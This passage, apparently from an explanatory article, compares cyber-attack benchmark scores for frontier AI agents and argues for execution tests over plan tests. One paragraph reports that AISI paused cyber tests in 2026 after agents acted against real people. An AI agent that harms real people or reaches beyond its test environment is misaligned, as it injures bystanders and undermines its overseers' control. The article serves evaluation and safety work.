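| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | CyScenarioBench, whole attacks in simulated settings | A single attempt | 5% |
| Anthropic | SCONE-Bench, 405 programs that handle money on a blockchain | Any of 8 attempts | 34% |
| OpenAI | Capture-the-flag tasks | Any of 12 attempts | 46% |
| OpenAI | 15 simulated networks | Any of 16 attempts | 56% |

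A score for the best of 16 attempts better estimates what a patient attacker could achieve, while a score for a single attempt shows how reliable the agent is. The same agent could score 34% on the first measure and 5% on the second, so comparing one company's best-of-16 score with another's single-attempt score would be a serious mistake.

CyScenarioBench allows a better comparison. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular, which built the benchmark, that the companies' figures are comparable. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of its runs, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% and Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7%. In Irregular's later assessment, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

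OpenAI's simulated networks require the model to plan for an abstract goal and then carry out the plan, but the test scores only the outcome, so an agent can recover from a poor plan and succeed, or fail despite a good one. According to Constantin, AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's judgment that both Astra models have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. Completed attacks in outside testing support such a judgment much more strongly than a well-written plan would.

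Biology has no equally direct test. The closest are harmless stand-ins, such as the laboratory tasks given to novices, but models may change a lot before the results appear.

### Early warnings and execution tests

Plan tests are useful as an early warning because they are cheap and fairly safe. A company can run one on every new version of a model, including in fields where it can't let anyone carry out the plan. If the scores rise sharply, the company can start preparing a more expensive test. Zero Energy took five months to build, so testers who wait for clear signs of danger before starting may finish too late.

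People who want to require execution tests can argue that plan scores both overstate and understate danger. A high score may reflect judges' preference for plausible writing, and could lead a company to restrict a harmless model. A capableagent may score low because it refused, had a small budget or wrote a flawed plan that it would have corrected after its first failure. Completed tasks also reveal abilities that evaluators didn't think to ask about in a plan, such as repairing a broken tool.

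Execution tests have their own dangers, as the 2026 incidents showed. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents acted against real people. It tightened internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reassessed its test design, and by October it could resume most of the paused tests. Plan tests would have exposed nobody to that risk, but AISI would not have learned from them that the agents behaved this way.

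Execution tests can still overstate or understate danger. A test network without defenders makes an attack look easier than it would be on a guarded network, and a small token budget makes it look harder. But testers can measure these effects by adding defenders or raising the budget, whereas rereading a plan can't show what would happen after its first step fails.

A high plan score is therefore a sensible reason to run an execution test, or to add protections at once where no such test is possible. Skipping the test because of a low plan score is hard to justify, especially for an agent that can act by itself, learn from its failures and try again easily.
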